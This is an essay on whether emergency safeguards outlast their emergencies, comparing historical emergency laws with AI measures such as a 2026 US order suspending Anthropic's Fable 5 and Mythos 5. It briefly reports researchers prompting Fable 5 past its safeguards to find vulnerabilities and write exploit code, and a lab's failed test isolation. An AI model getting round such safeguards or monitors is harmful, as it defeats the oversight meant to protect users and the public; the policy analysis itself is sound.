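# How long emergency AI safeguards last, and whether to treat them as permanent

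## What is an interim safeguard, and in what ways can it fail to last?

An interim safeguard is a protective measure that someone adopts quickly, under pressure, and intends to replace, review or withdraw later. Examples include a curfew after a riot and a filter that programmers add to an online service the night after an attack. Governments and companies have adopted several such measures for artificial intelligence since 2023. One example is a US order of June 2026.

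On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its new models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the order by the count of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Some of the order's effects outlasted it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks suspicious ones. It blocks harmless coding requests more often than the old classifier did. Anthropic also promised officials expanded early access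 to some future models, and it gave no end date for either measure.

How long does a safeguard last when people adopt it in a hurry and call it temporary? Would they do better to plan as if it were permanent from the first day?

A measure's title is a poor guide to whether it is temporary. On April 10, 2026, five Chinese agencies issued "Interim Measures" for AI services that imitate human companions. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) describes the measures as having 32 articles, with provisions on complaint channels, notice when a service closes, and tiered supervision, roughly as one would expect of a standing regulation. China's "Interim Measures" for generative AI date from 2023, and *The Law of Stop* (2026), a survey of the powers to halt AI systems in forty legal and policy instruments, still lists them.

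The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a safeguard as a protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Here the word also covers measures against other hazards, because most emergency AI measures are less than four years old, while older fields have records that go back decades.

### Legal orders, physical barriers and software controls

A legal order requires or forbids certain actions and sets a penalty for violations. Officials can issue one quickly (the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic as little as ninety minutes to comply). It stays legally in force without upkeep, but someone still has to enforce it.

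How long an interim safeguard lasts depends largely on its text. An expiry clause, or sunset clause, ends a law or order on a set date unless someone renews it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that temporary and permanent laws differ only in their default rule. If the legislature does nothing, the temporary law expires and the permanent one stays in force. The default often decides the outcome because passing any law takes so much time and bargaining.

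An exit condition allows people to loosen or remove a safeguard once a stated fact or test result is established, instead of on a set date. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how states might end an agreement that caps the computing power used to train AI. He calls a condition for raising the cap a relaxation condition, and a condition that definitively ends the agreement a termination condition. A date is easy to check but may have little to do with whether the danger has passed. An exit condition can follow the danger more closely, but it invites arguments over whether the parties have met it. Negotiators seem to have avoided those arguments so far. Finke examined major arms-control and environmental treaties, among them the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none that specifies criteria for ending the whole treaty. They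 mainly set out how a single state may leave.

A physical barrier separates people from a hazard. Examples include a wall, the shelter that Soviet crews built over the wrecked Chernobyl reactor in 1986, and the gap left when engineers keep a computer off every network. A barrier is appealing largely because it works whether or not anyone obeys it, but it ages whatever its legal status. Engineers plan for this with a design life, the period for which a structure or system should work with normal upkeep. A thirty-year design life is therefore a forecast for a structure that someone inspects and repairs throughout those thirty years.

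Software controls are code or settings that restrict what a program or its users can do. Developers make an AI model through training runs, in which computers adjust a huge set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on its training data. The weights are effectively the model, since anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes the risks of such a release as irreversible and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove. A software control on an open-weight model may therefore last only until a user decides to remove it.

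An AI agent is an AI that plans and carries out tasks over many steps, such as creating files or taking actions on the web, with little or no human oversight. Developers often confine agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems and the internet. They also use monitors, programs or people that watch what an AI does and raise an alarm or step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's classifier is a monitor that can step in by blocking.

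These kinds of safeguard overlap. A sandbox is software running on physical machines, and some sandboxes rely on a missing network cable as well as on code. A safeguard can also change kind. In June 2026, the government's worry about Fable 5 led first to an export-control order and later, in part, to a classifier. The distinction is still useful because the kinds wear out differently. Engineers can estimate how fast weather and corrosion will degrade a roof. Software controls are subject to configuration drift, in which administrators install updates, grant exceptions and add connections, gradually moving the settings away from those under which people tested the system and judged it safe. People also look for ways around software controls and share what they find, and Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks, the techniques for getting past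 a model's safeguards. It would therefore be hard to give a software control a design life, as engineers do for a bridge.

### Three bad outcomes

**The measure outlives its purpose.** US agencies may skip the usual public consultation on a new rule when they have "good cause", such as an emergency. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) reports that courts have upheld this exception years after the event that caused the emergency, and cites the aviation regulator's rules on suspending and revoking pilots' certificates as an example.

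A safeguard's age alone does not prove that it has outlived its purpose, since the danger may have lasted just as long. A critic also needs to know what the purpose was and what would count as achieving it, and measures written in a hurry often leave both vague. Meanwhile, the safeguard can do harm even if the effect on each person is small. For example, the new Fable 5 classifier blocks some programmers' ordinary requests.

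**The measure lapses while the danger remains.** On June 21, 2021, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, adopted an emergency standard to protect healthcare workers from COVID-19. It withdrew most of the standard on December 27 because the law expects a permanent standard to replace an emergency one within about six months, and OSHA could not finish in time. In its withdrawal notice, *COVID-19 Healthcare ETS* (2021), OSHA described the danger to these workers as still "of the highest concern", with the Omicron variant then spreading, and strongly encouraged employers to keep following the withdrawn rules voluntarily.

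**A safeguard can stay in force on paper after it has stopped working.** If nobody notices, this is called silent failure. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) recounts that in late May 2026 OpenAI first saw internet access that its test isolation should have prevented, but did not connect the problem to a break-in at another company until July 20. This failure was not wholly silent, because OpenAI had early signs but was slow to see what they meant. That may well be the more common pattern.

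Legal orders can end up in a similar state. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of public records that could verify implementation of fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements. Agencies may have implemented others without leaving public evidence, so an outsider cannot easily tell which requirements they still follow and which they have dropped.

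Engineers can partly address silent failure by making a safeguard fail-closed, which means that the activity it guards stops when the safeguard breaks. For example, if a machine will not start unless it detects that its safety guard is in place, the operator soon learns of any fault. Under an ordinary legal prohibition, by contrast, the forbidden activity can resume if inspectors stop coming, even though the text of the law is unchanged. A license that expires unless the regulator renews it is closer to fail-closed.

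An expiry clause makes a safeguard less likely to outlive its purpose but more likely to lapse too early. Removing the clause has the opposite effect. Neither choice does much about a safeguard that has stopped working, because a date in a statute doesn't show whether a sandbox still works.

### What "permanent" can mean

Someone who proposes to treat an emergency measure as permanent may be referring to its legal authority, the quality of its engineering, or the money and people that keep it going. These are largely independent, and using "permanent" for all of them causes a good deal of confusion.

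A measure has permanent legal authority when the power behind it has no end date and a successor cannot easily cancel it. The Atlantic Council, discussing the Fable 5 order, warns that executive measures "can be undone as easily as they are made", and argues for an act of Congress that would also bind the next administration. Federal rules on the government's own use of AI partly support this. An executive order of December 2020 required agencies to keep an inventory of their AI systems. A 2024 memorandum added a duty to notify people affected by AI and let them opt out. The memorandum that replaced it in April 2025 removed both requirements, but the inventories survived. Gaikwad and colleagues take the loss of the notice duty as a sign that the form of a duty matters. That seems right, although the change of administration and the fact that keeping a list is politically easy probably mattered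 too.

The OSHA standard split in a similar way, though it was a single document. Its requirements for logging and reporting COVID-19 cases stayed in effect after the rest ended, because OSHA had adopted them under a different section of the law. In January 2022, a hospital manager was therefore still legally required to record infections among staff, but had only advice, backed by OSHA's more general rules, on many of the steps meant to prevent them.

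Permanent engineering quality means that a safeguard can do its job for as long as the hazard lasts. A barrier needs a design life at least as long as the hazard, or a practical way to be replaced before it fails. Software needs something closer to repeated proof. Developers and regulators increasingly rely on a safety case, a written argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. That argument goes out of date when its assumptions do. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) compares AI governance with aviation, where a standard called DO-330 defines which changes to a software tool require fresh approval and puts the burden of proof on the applicant. The paper finds no AI governance document that declares when it goes out of date, so the default is "implicit permanent validity". This finding may be a little harsh, because the paper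 applies its own, fairly demanding test of what such a declaration must contain. It is still plausible that a rule can remain legally valid for years after the tests that justified it have stopped describing the system in use.

A safeguard has a permanent budget and owner when a named office has the duty to maintain it and receives money to do so every year. The US Army is one of the country's most durable institutions, but it has always had temporary funding because the Constitution limits military appropriations to two-year periods, as Gersen recounts. Congress has kept renewing the money, which suggests that an institution can survive on a temporary budget where political support is strong and steady, but safeguards that the public has forgotten cannot count on such support.

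In other cases, an office exists but lacks the means to do its job. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models, already works with developers under agreements. The Atlantic Council would like it to lead safety reviews, but describes it as underfunded, without a confirmed director and without authority to restrict a model. In North Carolina's AI plan of July 2026, each of the 25 recommendations has an owner and a date, but protections that would let a resident challenge a decision made with AI remain advisory. Gaikwad and colleagues recommend naming the statute, rule, budget line or contract clause that will enforce each recommendation.

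The same distinctions apply to Anthropic's new classifier. It has an owner in Anthropic, which says it will keep refining its safeguards and is creating a team to watch around the clock for reports of serious jailbreaks. By the company's account, the engineering is provisional because new jailbreaks will keep appearing. The classifier's legal basis is even less secure, because it depends on Anthropic's choice and perhaps on terms the company negotiated privately with the Commerce Department. Future managers could therefore weaken the classifier without a legislative vote. If a statute required one, that requirement could remain in force long after the last engineer who understood the classifier had left.

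## Do emergency laws outlast their emergencies?

The economist Milton Friedman popularized the line that nothing is so permanent as a temporary government program. Some of the examples people cite for it are striking, but they are a biased sample, because a temporary law that survives for fifty years attracts lawsuits and books, while one that expires on schedule is soon forgotten. The famous cases would therefore make temporary laws look durable even if most of them ended on time. A fair test has to include measures that ended, and ideally would use a complete list of one kind of measure.

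### Measures that stayed

On November 21, 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974. It banned the Irish Republican Army (IRA), let police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge, and let ministers exclude people from Great Britain. The powers would lapse after six months unless Parliament renewed them. Parliament renewed them, then passed replacement Acts in 1976, 1984 and 1989, each with "Temporary Provisions" in its title. The Terrorism Act 2000, which has no expiry clause, replaced the last of these in February 2001.

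The law therefore stayed temporary for 26 years and then became permanent. It is less clear whether it outlasted its emergency, because the IRA was still setting off large bombs in London and Manchester in 1996. Parliament's next step is stronger evidence for Friedman's line. Most of the violence had ended by 2000, but Parliament kept the bans and the extended detention and applied them to every kind of terrorism. It dropped the exclusion orders and required a judge to approve extended detention.

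Israel declared a state of emergency in May 1948, within days of its founding, and has been under one ever since. Under a law that took effect in 1996, the Knesset, Israel's parliament, must renew it at least once a year. Its age is again weak evidence that it has outlasted its emergency, since the country has fought repeated wars. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026), a study of emergency powers in blockchains that borrows from constitutional theory, offers another reason it has lasted. Other legal provisions may be valid only while the declaration stands, so ending it would end them too.

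A more recent case began in May 2021, when a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which had relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines, issued two binding cybersecurity directives that May and July. Operators had to report attacks quickly, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and take specified protective steps. TSA used an emergency procedure that skips public comment, and it wrote the directives to expire after a year. It then renewed and revised them each year, and they were in their fourth year when it proposed a permanent rule in November 2024.

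OSHA also failed to finish a permanent rule in time, and it withdrew most of its COVID-19 standard for healthcare workers while the danger remained. TSA's protections continued, mainly because TSA, unlike OSHA, could lawfully renew its temporary directives.

### The American emergencies, counted

The United States has something close to a complete list of its national emergencies, which a fair test needs. In 1973, a Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in effect, as the journalist Becky Little recounts. The oldest was Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four and made future declarations lapse after a year unless the president renews them.

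The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, lists 91 declarations up to June 24, 2026 in its table *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026). About 47 were still in force, going by the renewals recorded there, and the status of a few more is unclear because no president formally renewed or ended them. President Trump declared another emergency on August 27 to keep foreign-made equipment that could be used for sabotage out of the power grid, according to *Спецрежимный президент*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. That would bring the number in force to about 48, the same number as in The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*.

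The oldest US national emergency still in effect dates from November 14, 1979, ten days after the hostage crisis began at the US embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but on November 3, 2026, the president extended the emergency into its 48th year.

The count of what is still in force supports the saying, but it has the same bias as a list of famous cases. Tracking every emergency in an older group is more informative. The Brennan Center's table lists 28 emergencies declared before 2000. By mid-2026, 21 had ended, six were still running and the status of one was unclear. On this count, most temporary declarations end, though often after a decade or more.

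However, some of those policies continued after their declarations ended. Five of the 21 were successive declarations titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations", and a sixth, from August 2001, is still in force. A 1994 declaration, also still in force, absorbed three more that dealt with weapons proliferation. At most 13 of the 28 therefore ended outright, and later orders on terrorism and the Balkans took over a few of those. Counting declarations thus greatly overstates how often the policies themselves ended.

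Many of the emergencies that ended cleanly did so after an event that everyone could see, whereas terrorism has no comparable end point. The emergency over Nicaragua ended in March 1990, weeks after the Sandinista government lost an election, and the one over Panama ended a few months after US troops removed Manuel Noriega. The emergency over South Africa ended in July 1991, as its parliament was repealing the apartheid laws. Emergencies over disasters and epidemics follow the same pattern. The proclamation issued after Hurricane Katrina lasted eight weeks. Nobody renewed the 2009 swine flu emergency, and the COVID-19 emergency ended after three years.

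This list is limited as evidence about safeguards because most of the declarations are the legal basis for economic sanctions, which presidents have come to use as an ordinary tool of foreign policy. A sanctions program may last for decades because the underlying dispute does, so we can infer fairly little from it about curfews or safety rules.

### Measures that ended

The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, is the best-known American case of surveillance powers that lapsed. The Act set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire on December 31, 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two, along with a related power from 2004. One of the two let investigators demand business records, and the other let them follow a suspect from phone to phone without a new warrant. In 2015 the three powers lapsed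 for about a day, until Congress restored them with limits that ended the bulk collection of phone records.

The last extension ran out on March 15, 2020. The House had passed a bill to renew the powers a few days earlier, but the Senate did not pass its amended version until May. President Trump then threatened a veto, and the two chambers never agreed on a text. Investigators could still use the powers in cases that had begun before the lapse. Only two of the original 16 provisions lapsed, more than eighteen years after Congress adopted them; the other 14 had become permanent.

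Covid-19 measures ended far more reliably. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 limited most of its temporary powers to two years and required a House of Commons vote every six months. Ministers gave up some of the powers early, and most of the rest expired in March 2022. But Parliament made one part permanent that year, the wider use of video links in court hearings.

Emergency powers can shrink as well as grow. In several American states, governors came out of the Covid-19 emergency with less power than they had before it. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely. Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution in 2021 so that a declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Kentucky, Ohio and other states passed their own limits, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, which calls the reforms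 "reactive and unnecessarily partisan" because they came only after governors had used the powers.

*Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) surveys 409 laws, proposals and policies on online misinformation from around the world, dated 1995 to 2025. Expiry clauses and mandatory reviews were uncommon, except among measures adopted in response to Covid-19. Of the full set, 282 are in force. Governments or courts have repealed, withdrawn or struck down 34, a substantial part of which were Covid measures with fixed end dates.

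That finding has limits. The set includes bills that never became law, and 138 of the 409 date from 2024 and 2025, so many have barely had time to end. The Covid measures had end dates, but they were also more likely to end because the pandemic faded. The survey supports a narrower conclusion, that legislators who regulate speech in a hurry seldom include an end date, and that a large share of the measures that have ended so far did so because they had one.

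### The European rule that lapsed and came back

A European Union rule on scanning private messages belongs on both lists. EU privacy law restricts how messaging companies may use the content of messages. In 2021, the EU agreed a temporary exemption that let companies voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse material and report it. The exemption was meant to last three years while legislators finished a permanent law. They didn't finish, and in 2024 they extended it to April 3, 2026.

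As that date approached, the European Parliament was willing to extend it again, to August 2027, but on narrower terms. Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027* (2026) reports that companies would be allowed to look only for known images or flagged material, and only among users whom a judicial authority had reason to suspect. They could not scan end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. More than 800 scientists and researchers had warned the Parliament that current tools could not detect such material reliably across hundreds of millions of users. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted the exemption to continue without judicial review. Parliament rejected that, and the exemption lapsed.

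Voluntary detection stopped when the old rule lapsed, according to The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to reinstate temporary rules for detecting child abuse online*. Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal* reports that by July the Parliament had accepted that it could not easily require a court's involvement and was asking only for encrypted services to be excluded. The Council agreed because it wanted to act quickly after the lapse, according to Bicer (2026) in *EU reinstates temporary rules allowing online child abuse detection*. Ministers gave final approval on July 23, 2026, nearly four months after the old rule ended. The new rule runs until April 3, 2028, and exempts services including WhatsApp and Signal.

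The three-year stopgap is now due to last almost seven years, with one gap. The lapse did change the rule, which now explicitly excludes encrypted services. But it didn't settle whether the scanning works well enough to be justified, and the permanent law is still under negotiation. Child-protection advocates would also call the scanning the safeguard, while privacy advocates would say the safeguard is the law that the exemption suspends.

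### Why temporary measures stay

Several mechanisms keep a temporary measure alive, and most long-lived measures have more than one of them at work.

The first adoption of an emergency measure is news, but renewal becomes routine, and an official can largely copy the tenth renewal from the ninth. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) points out that President Trump extended his "National Energy Emergency" for a year in January 2026 without any further explanation. The emergency declared three days after the September 11 attacks is now in its 26th year, and the latest renewal rests on little more than the statement that the terrorist threat continues. Britain's Parliament had proper debates on its terrorism law, but the outcome was seldom in doubt. Lord Jellicoe, who reviewed that law for the government in 1983, recommended dropping "Temporary Provisions" from the title because the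 words no longer described it, but Parliament kept them.

A second reason emergency measures last is that other rules come to depend on them. Israel's law on detention without trial, passed in 1979, applies only while a state of emergency exists. American export controls also came to depend on emergencies. Congress let the underlying statute expire several times, and presidents declared emergencies to keep the regulations in force. Congress passed a permanent export-control law in 2018, but a few leftover sanctions provisions still depended on the emergency, and the president renewed it again in August 2025. Even the settlement of a crisis can come to depend on the emergency officially continuing. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) extends that emergency for another year because relations have not returned to normal and the parties are still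 carrying out the January 1981 agreements that freed the hostages.

Dependence is probably the hardest of these mechanisms to undo, because it grows with time and is easy for outsiders to miss. According to Diamond, declaring a national emergency makes available nearly 100 statutory provisions that have no other meaningful condition for their use. An official who wanted to end an old emergency would first have to find out which of those provisions people were relying on.

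Some groups also benefit from a measure and would lose if it ended. Federal agencies have used the energy emergency to keep coal plants from retiring and to shorten environmental reviews for energy and mining projects, which benefits mining companies and some project developers. Often the government itself benefits, because a measure keeps its options open. In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down a 40 percent tariff that the president had imposed under a national emergency concerning Brazil, but he still renewed the emergency in July. The renewal changed nothing in practice but preserved the legal basis for later sanctions or other steps, according to *Casa Branca renova por mais um ano a emergência nacional*, a report by the Brazilian broadcaster Jovem Pan. A group can benefit from a renewal without having caused it, and none of these examples includes evidence of lobbying for one.

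Fear of blame gives officials a reason to renew emergency powers. An official who lets a counterterrorism power lapse the month before an attack can expect to be blamed, whether or not the power would have helped, but will rarely be criticized for renewing a useless one. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* quotes Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official who worked with the post-2001 terrorism sanctions. Nobody decided that the framework should be permanent, she wrote, but "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic". She also thinks the framework has not meaningfully disrupted illicit finance. This is one person's recollection, and such motives are seldom documented, so it is hard to say how much fear of blame affects renewals. It clearly doesn't always prevent a lapse, since in March 2020 Congress let surveillance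 powers expire that officials had defended for years as essential.

Finally, emergency powers may last because nobody acts to remove them. The Act of 1976 required Congress to consider every six months whether each emergency should end. Congress has met for this purpose only a handful of times, according to *The Sweeping Presidential Powers Allowed by National Emergencies*, by the Washington watchdog group POGO. It has ended only one, the Covid-19 emergency, in April 2023. Ending one has also become harder, because the Act originally let both chambers do so by simple majority without the president's signature, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision, *INS v. Chadha*, made that unconstitutional. Now the president can veto the resolution, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress voted to end his emergency at the Mexican border, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber.

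When no one is responsible for removing a measure, officials can even lose track of whether it is in force. The Brennan Center found that a second Iran emergency, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in early 2018 because of a mistimed renewal. The president then "continued" it as though it had never lapsed. No president seems ever to have ended or renewed the emergency attached to a 1980 order on Iran.

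### Is there a ratchet?

The economic historian Robert Higgs compared the growth of government in emergencies to a ratchet, a mechanism that turns one way and locks against turning back. His *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) studies how the American government grew through two world wars and the Great Depression. In his account, the public demands action in a crisis, and the government takes on new powers. When the crisis passes, the government gives up some of them but keeps more power than it would have had without the crisis. The next crisis starts from that higher level.

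Higgs measured growth mainly by the range of decisions that officials control, since spending can fall back while authority stays. Part of his explanation is that agencies, laws and court rulings survive, and later officials can reuse them. For example, Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933 under a statute that Congress had passed in 1917 for use against wartime enemies. The other part is that people's beliefs change. Those who have lived under rationing or price controls get used to them, and a power that once seemed outrageous becomes a normal option.

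The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule attacked ratchet arguments in a 2003 article, *Accommodating Emergencies*, and again in their book *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They wrote mainly about civil liberties, whereas Higgs wrote largely about the economy, and they wanted to show that courts should defer to the government in emergencies. A ratchet would count against deference, because each concession would be permanent.

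Their first objection is historical. Lincoln suspended the right to challenge detention in court, Woodrow Wilson's government jailed critics of the First World War, and Roosevelt's government interned Japanese Americans. All of these policies ended, and by most measures Americans had stronger civil liberties in 2000 than in 1860. If each war had ratcheted those liberties down, very few should have been left. They also see no reason for the ratchet to work in only one direction. If laws are hard to repeal, so are laws that protect liberty, including those that legislators pass in reaction to abuses. And a measure may survive because it turned out to be useful. A government can learn something in a crisis that would have helped it earlier, in which case keeping the new rule is not a failure.

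The cases in this section include evidence for both sides. Britain's terrorism law closely fits Higgs's theory, including the partial retreat on exclusion orders. So does the PATRIOT Act, with 14 provisions made permanent and a few given up. TSA moved from voluntary guidelines to binding orders and then proposed permanent binding rules. The states' reaction to Covid-19 went in the opposite direction, which is a serious problem for any version of the theory that predicts movement in only one direction. The National Emergencies Act was a similar reaction, although presidents soon adapted to it.

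Posner and Vermeule's point about usefulness holds for some surviving measures, such as video links in British courts, but applying it generally would require evidence that renewals usually don't provide. A measure's survival is some evidence of its value if officials check that it works before renewing it, but if they just copy last year's notice, a useless measure is as likely to survive as a useful one. Wood's account of the terrorism sanctions suggests that officials can keep renewing measures this way for a quarter of a century.

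The careful form of Higgs's theory is also hard to test, because it compares what happened with what would have happened without the crisis. Governments in most rich countries took on new tasks during the twentieth century, and they would have taken on some of them without any war. It seems best to treat the ratchet as a tendency that appears under certain conditions.

One of those conditions may be the number of independent parties that have to agree to a renewal. The president alone can renew an American national emergency, and some last for decades. In Britain the governing party normally controls the House of Commons, and the terrorism law never failed a renewal vote. The PATRIOT Act powers lapsed when the House, the Senate and the president could not agree on terms, and the European scanning rule lapsed when the Parliament and the Council could not agree. This pattern comes from a handful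 of cases that were not chosen at random. The same bodies had also renewed both measures before, so requiring more parties to agree seems to raise the chance of a lapse at each deadline without making one likely.

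## What has become of governments' emergency orders on AI?

Governments have issued emergency orders on AI only since 2023, so none could yet have lasted as long as the Iran emergency. Some have already ended. The US order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted less than three weeks, though how fully it ended is debatable, given the terms on which it ended.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report, and its order reached Anthropic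 at 5:21 p.m. on June 12.

The seriousness of the finding is disputed. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate.

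The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, according to a company blog, Digital Applied (2026). Commerce can use such a letter to require one company to get a license for a particular export, without publishing a rule or inviting comments. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even within the United States, so the order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Atlantic Council considers the tool a poor fit because export controls on AI usually target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, while this order cut off a whole class of users from a service already on sale.

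The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a permanent law that let officials act within an afternoon, with as little as ninety minutes' notice. Officials still had that power after they withdrew the order.

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, GovConWire reports. The model with fewer safeguards came back first because Commerce could approve its users one by one. On June 30, Commerce lifted the controls.

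In return, Anthropic agreed to search for security problems and fix them, to help write standards for later models, and to tell officials about malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific. Besides the early access to future models, the company promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, share its reports on attackers before publishing them, and give government researchers substantial computing power. It had also trained the new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time.

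The license requirement ended for both models on June 30, as Anthropic confirms, but access to Mythos 5 remained restricted under the terms of the settlement. This is why Stanciuc reports that Commerce cleared both models at once, while the Atlantic Council, describing the letter that lifted the controls, reports that Mythos 5 was to stay confined to approved US organizations. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organizations and was still coordinating with the government on its other partners, including foreign ones. Anthropic had chosen to limit Mythos 5 from the start, so some restriction would have existed anyway, but after June the government also had a say in who received it.

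The order therefore ended, and an agreement with Anthropic replaced it. Commerce often explains its restrictions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but it negotiated this agreement in private. Neither Anthropic's account nor the Atlantic Council's gives an end date for the commitments or for the limit on Mythos 5. Some of Anthropic's promises were not really new, since it had worked with government testers for nearly two years. It also says it wants such rules written into law for every developer. These facts suggest that the government did not force the whole arrangement on the company.

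Still, *License To Model*, a law-firm analysis published by Mondaq, describes the government's new review of advanced models as "voluntary" but backed by the threat of immediate export controls. A company that has already lost its main product for nineteen days knows what might happen if it refuses. On June 2, ten days before the Fable order, President Trump had ordered agencies to design the review. Within a week, Heath (2026) objected in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the plan relied on broad executive discretion and avoided ordinary rulemaking. The Fable order was then a concrete example of what Heath had objected to.

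In a second case, the White House issued no order but asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming model GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, as Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. OpenAI said it did not believe that such a process "should become the long-term default". The end of this limit is much harder to trace than the end of the Fable order, because there was no order to rescind and neither side had to announce when the request stopped applying. OpenAI has since released stronger models to the general public, which suggests that government selection of customers did not become the default, at least for its main products.

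In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord on AI regulation with Trump. The accord is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). As of December, the federal government relies mainly on promises from the leading developers, though Commerce can still send another letter if it thinks a company has broken a promise.

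### Italy's blocks and China's interim rules

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, had already used a similar approach more openly. On March 30, 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data immediately, citing a data leak and the lack of both age checks and a clear legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy. On April 11, the Garante published conditions with deadlines. OpenAI restored the service on April 28 after adding a fuller privacy notice, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

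The block lasted about four weeks, a little longer than the Fable order. Because the Garante published its conditions, other companies could see what it expected of a chatbot, and outsiders could check whether OpenAI complied. The investigation continued after the block ended, and in December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros. The company said it would appeal.

The Garante used the same kind of order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on January 30, 2025. DeepSeek's operators had told the regulator that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, although people could still reach the service on the web for at least some time. The Garante does not appear to have lifted this order. OpenAI wanted its Italian users back and could do what the regulator asked, but DeepSeek denied the regulator's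 authority, so there was no obvious point at which the two might agree that the problem was solved.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, by contrast, set no expiry date, and nobody expected them to end when one company changed its product. Seven agencies issued them in July 2023, and they took effect that August. They require providers to keep illegal content out of their services and to respect intellectual property in training. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

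Those measures are still in force more than three years later, and companies have registered hundreds of AI services under the system that developed around them. The government put a general AI law on its legislative plan in 2023 but later dropped it. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added a broad article on AI but did not replace the measures. Officials seem to have called the measures "interim" because they expected to revise them as the technology changed. Meanwhile, they have used the measures much like an ordinary regulation, and in 2026 they issued further interim rules for AI companions.

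### The chip controls

The US restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips also began with letters. In August 2022, Commerce told Nvidia and its rival AMD that they needed licenses to sell their most powerful AI chips to China. On October 7, 2022, it turned those instructions into a general "interim final rule". Such a rule takes effect before the agency has considered public comments, and the agency may revise it afterwards, but again "interim" does not mean that the rule has an end date.

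Commerce has revised the controls repeatedly. In October 2023 it covered chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the original limits, and in December 2024 it added the high-speed memory that AI chips need. It has also loosened them. In July 2025 it said it would grant licenses for the H20, a weaker chip made for China, after telling Nvidia in April that the chip would need them indefinitely. In January 2026 it changed its policy on the stronger H200 from presuming it would refuse applications to considering them case by case.

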